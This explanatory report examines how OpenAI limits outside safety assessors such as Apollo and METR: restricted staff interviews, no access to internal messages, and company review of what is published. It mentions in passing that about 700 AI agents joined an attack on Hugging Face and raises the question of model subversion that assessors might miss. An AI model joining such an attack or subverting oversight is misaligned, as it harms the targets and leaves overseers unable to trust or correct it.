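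In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says the assessors have nothing close to it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she points out that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that he had seen outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman made his promise.

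These limits matter most for questions about the company itself. Internal messages could show whether staff ignored a warning, and employees can tell an assessor which questions to ask. California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, so assessors who may speak freely only to approved employees could miss those with something to report.

Companies can also control what assessors publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. Under the new agreement, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

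OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also say when a redaction or a refusal to confirm something limits its conclusions, though readers would still not know what was missing.

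The dependence weakens favourable findings more than unfavourable ones. When outside investigators reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's control over the investigation gave readers little reason to doubt the finding, because the company had no interest in making the attack look worse. If Apollo reports that it found no subversion, readers will have to ask whether Apollo saw the places where subversion would appear.

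A public authority can avoid part of this problem. The AI Office, for example, can require a company to answer questions and can evaluate a model without an invitation. But it has to know what to ask for, and in November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred.
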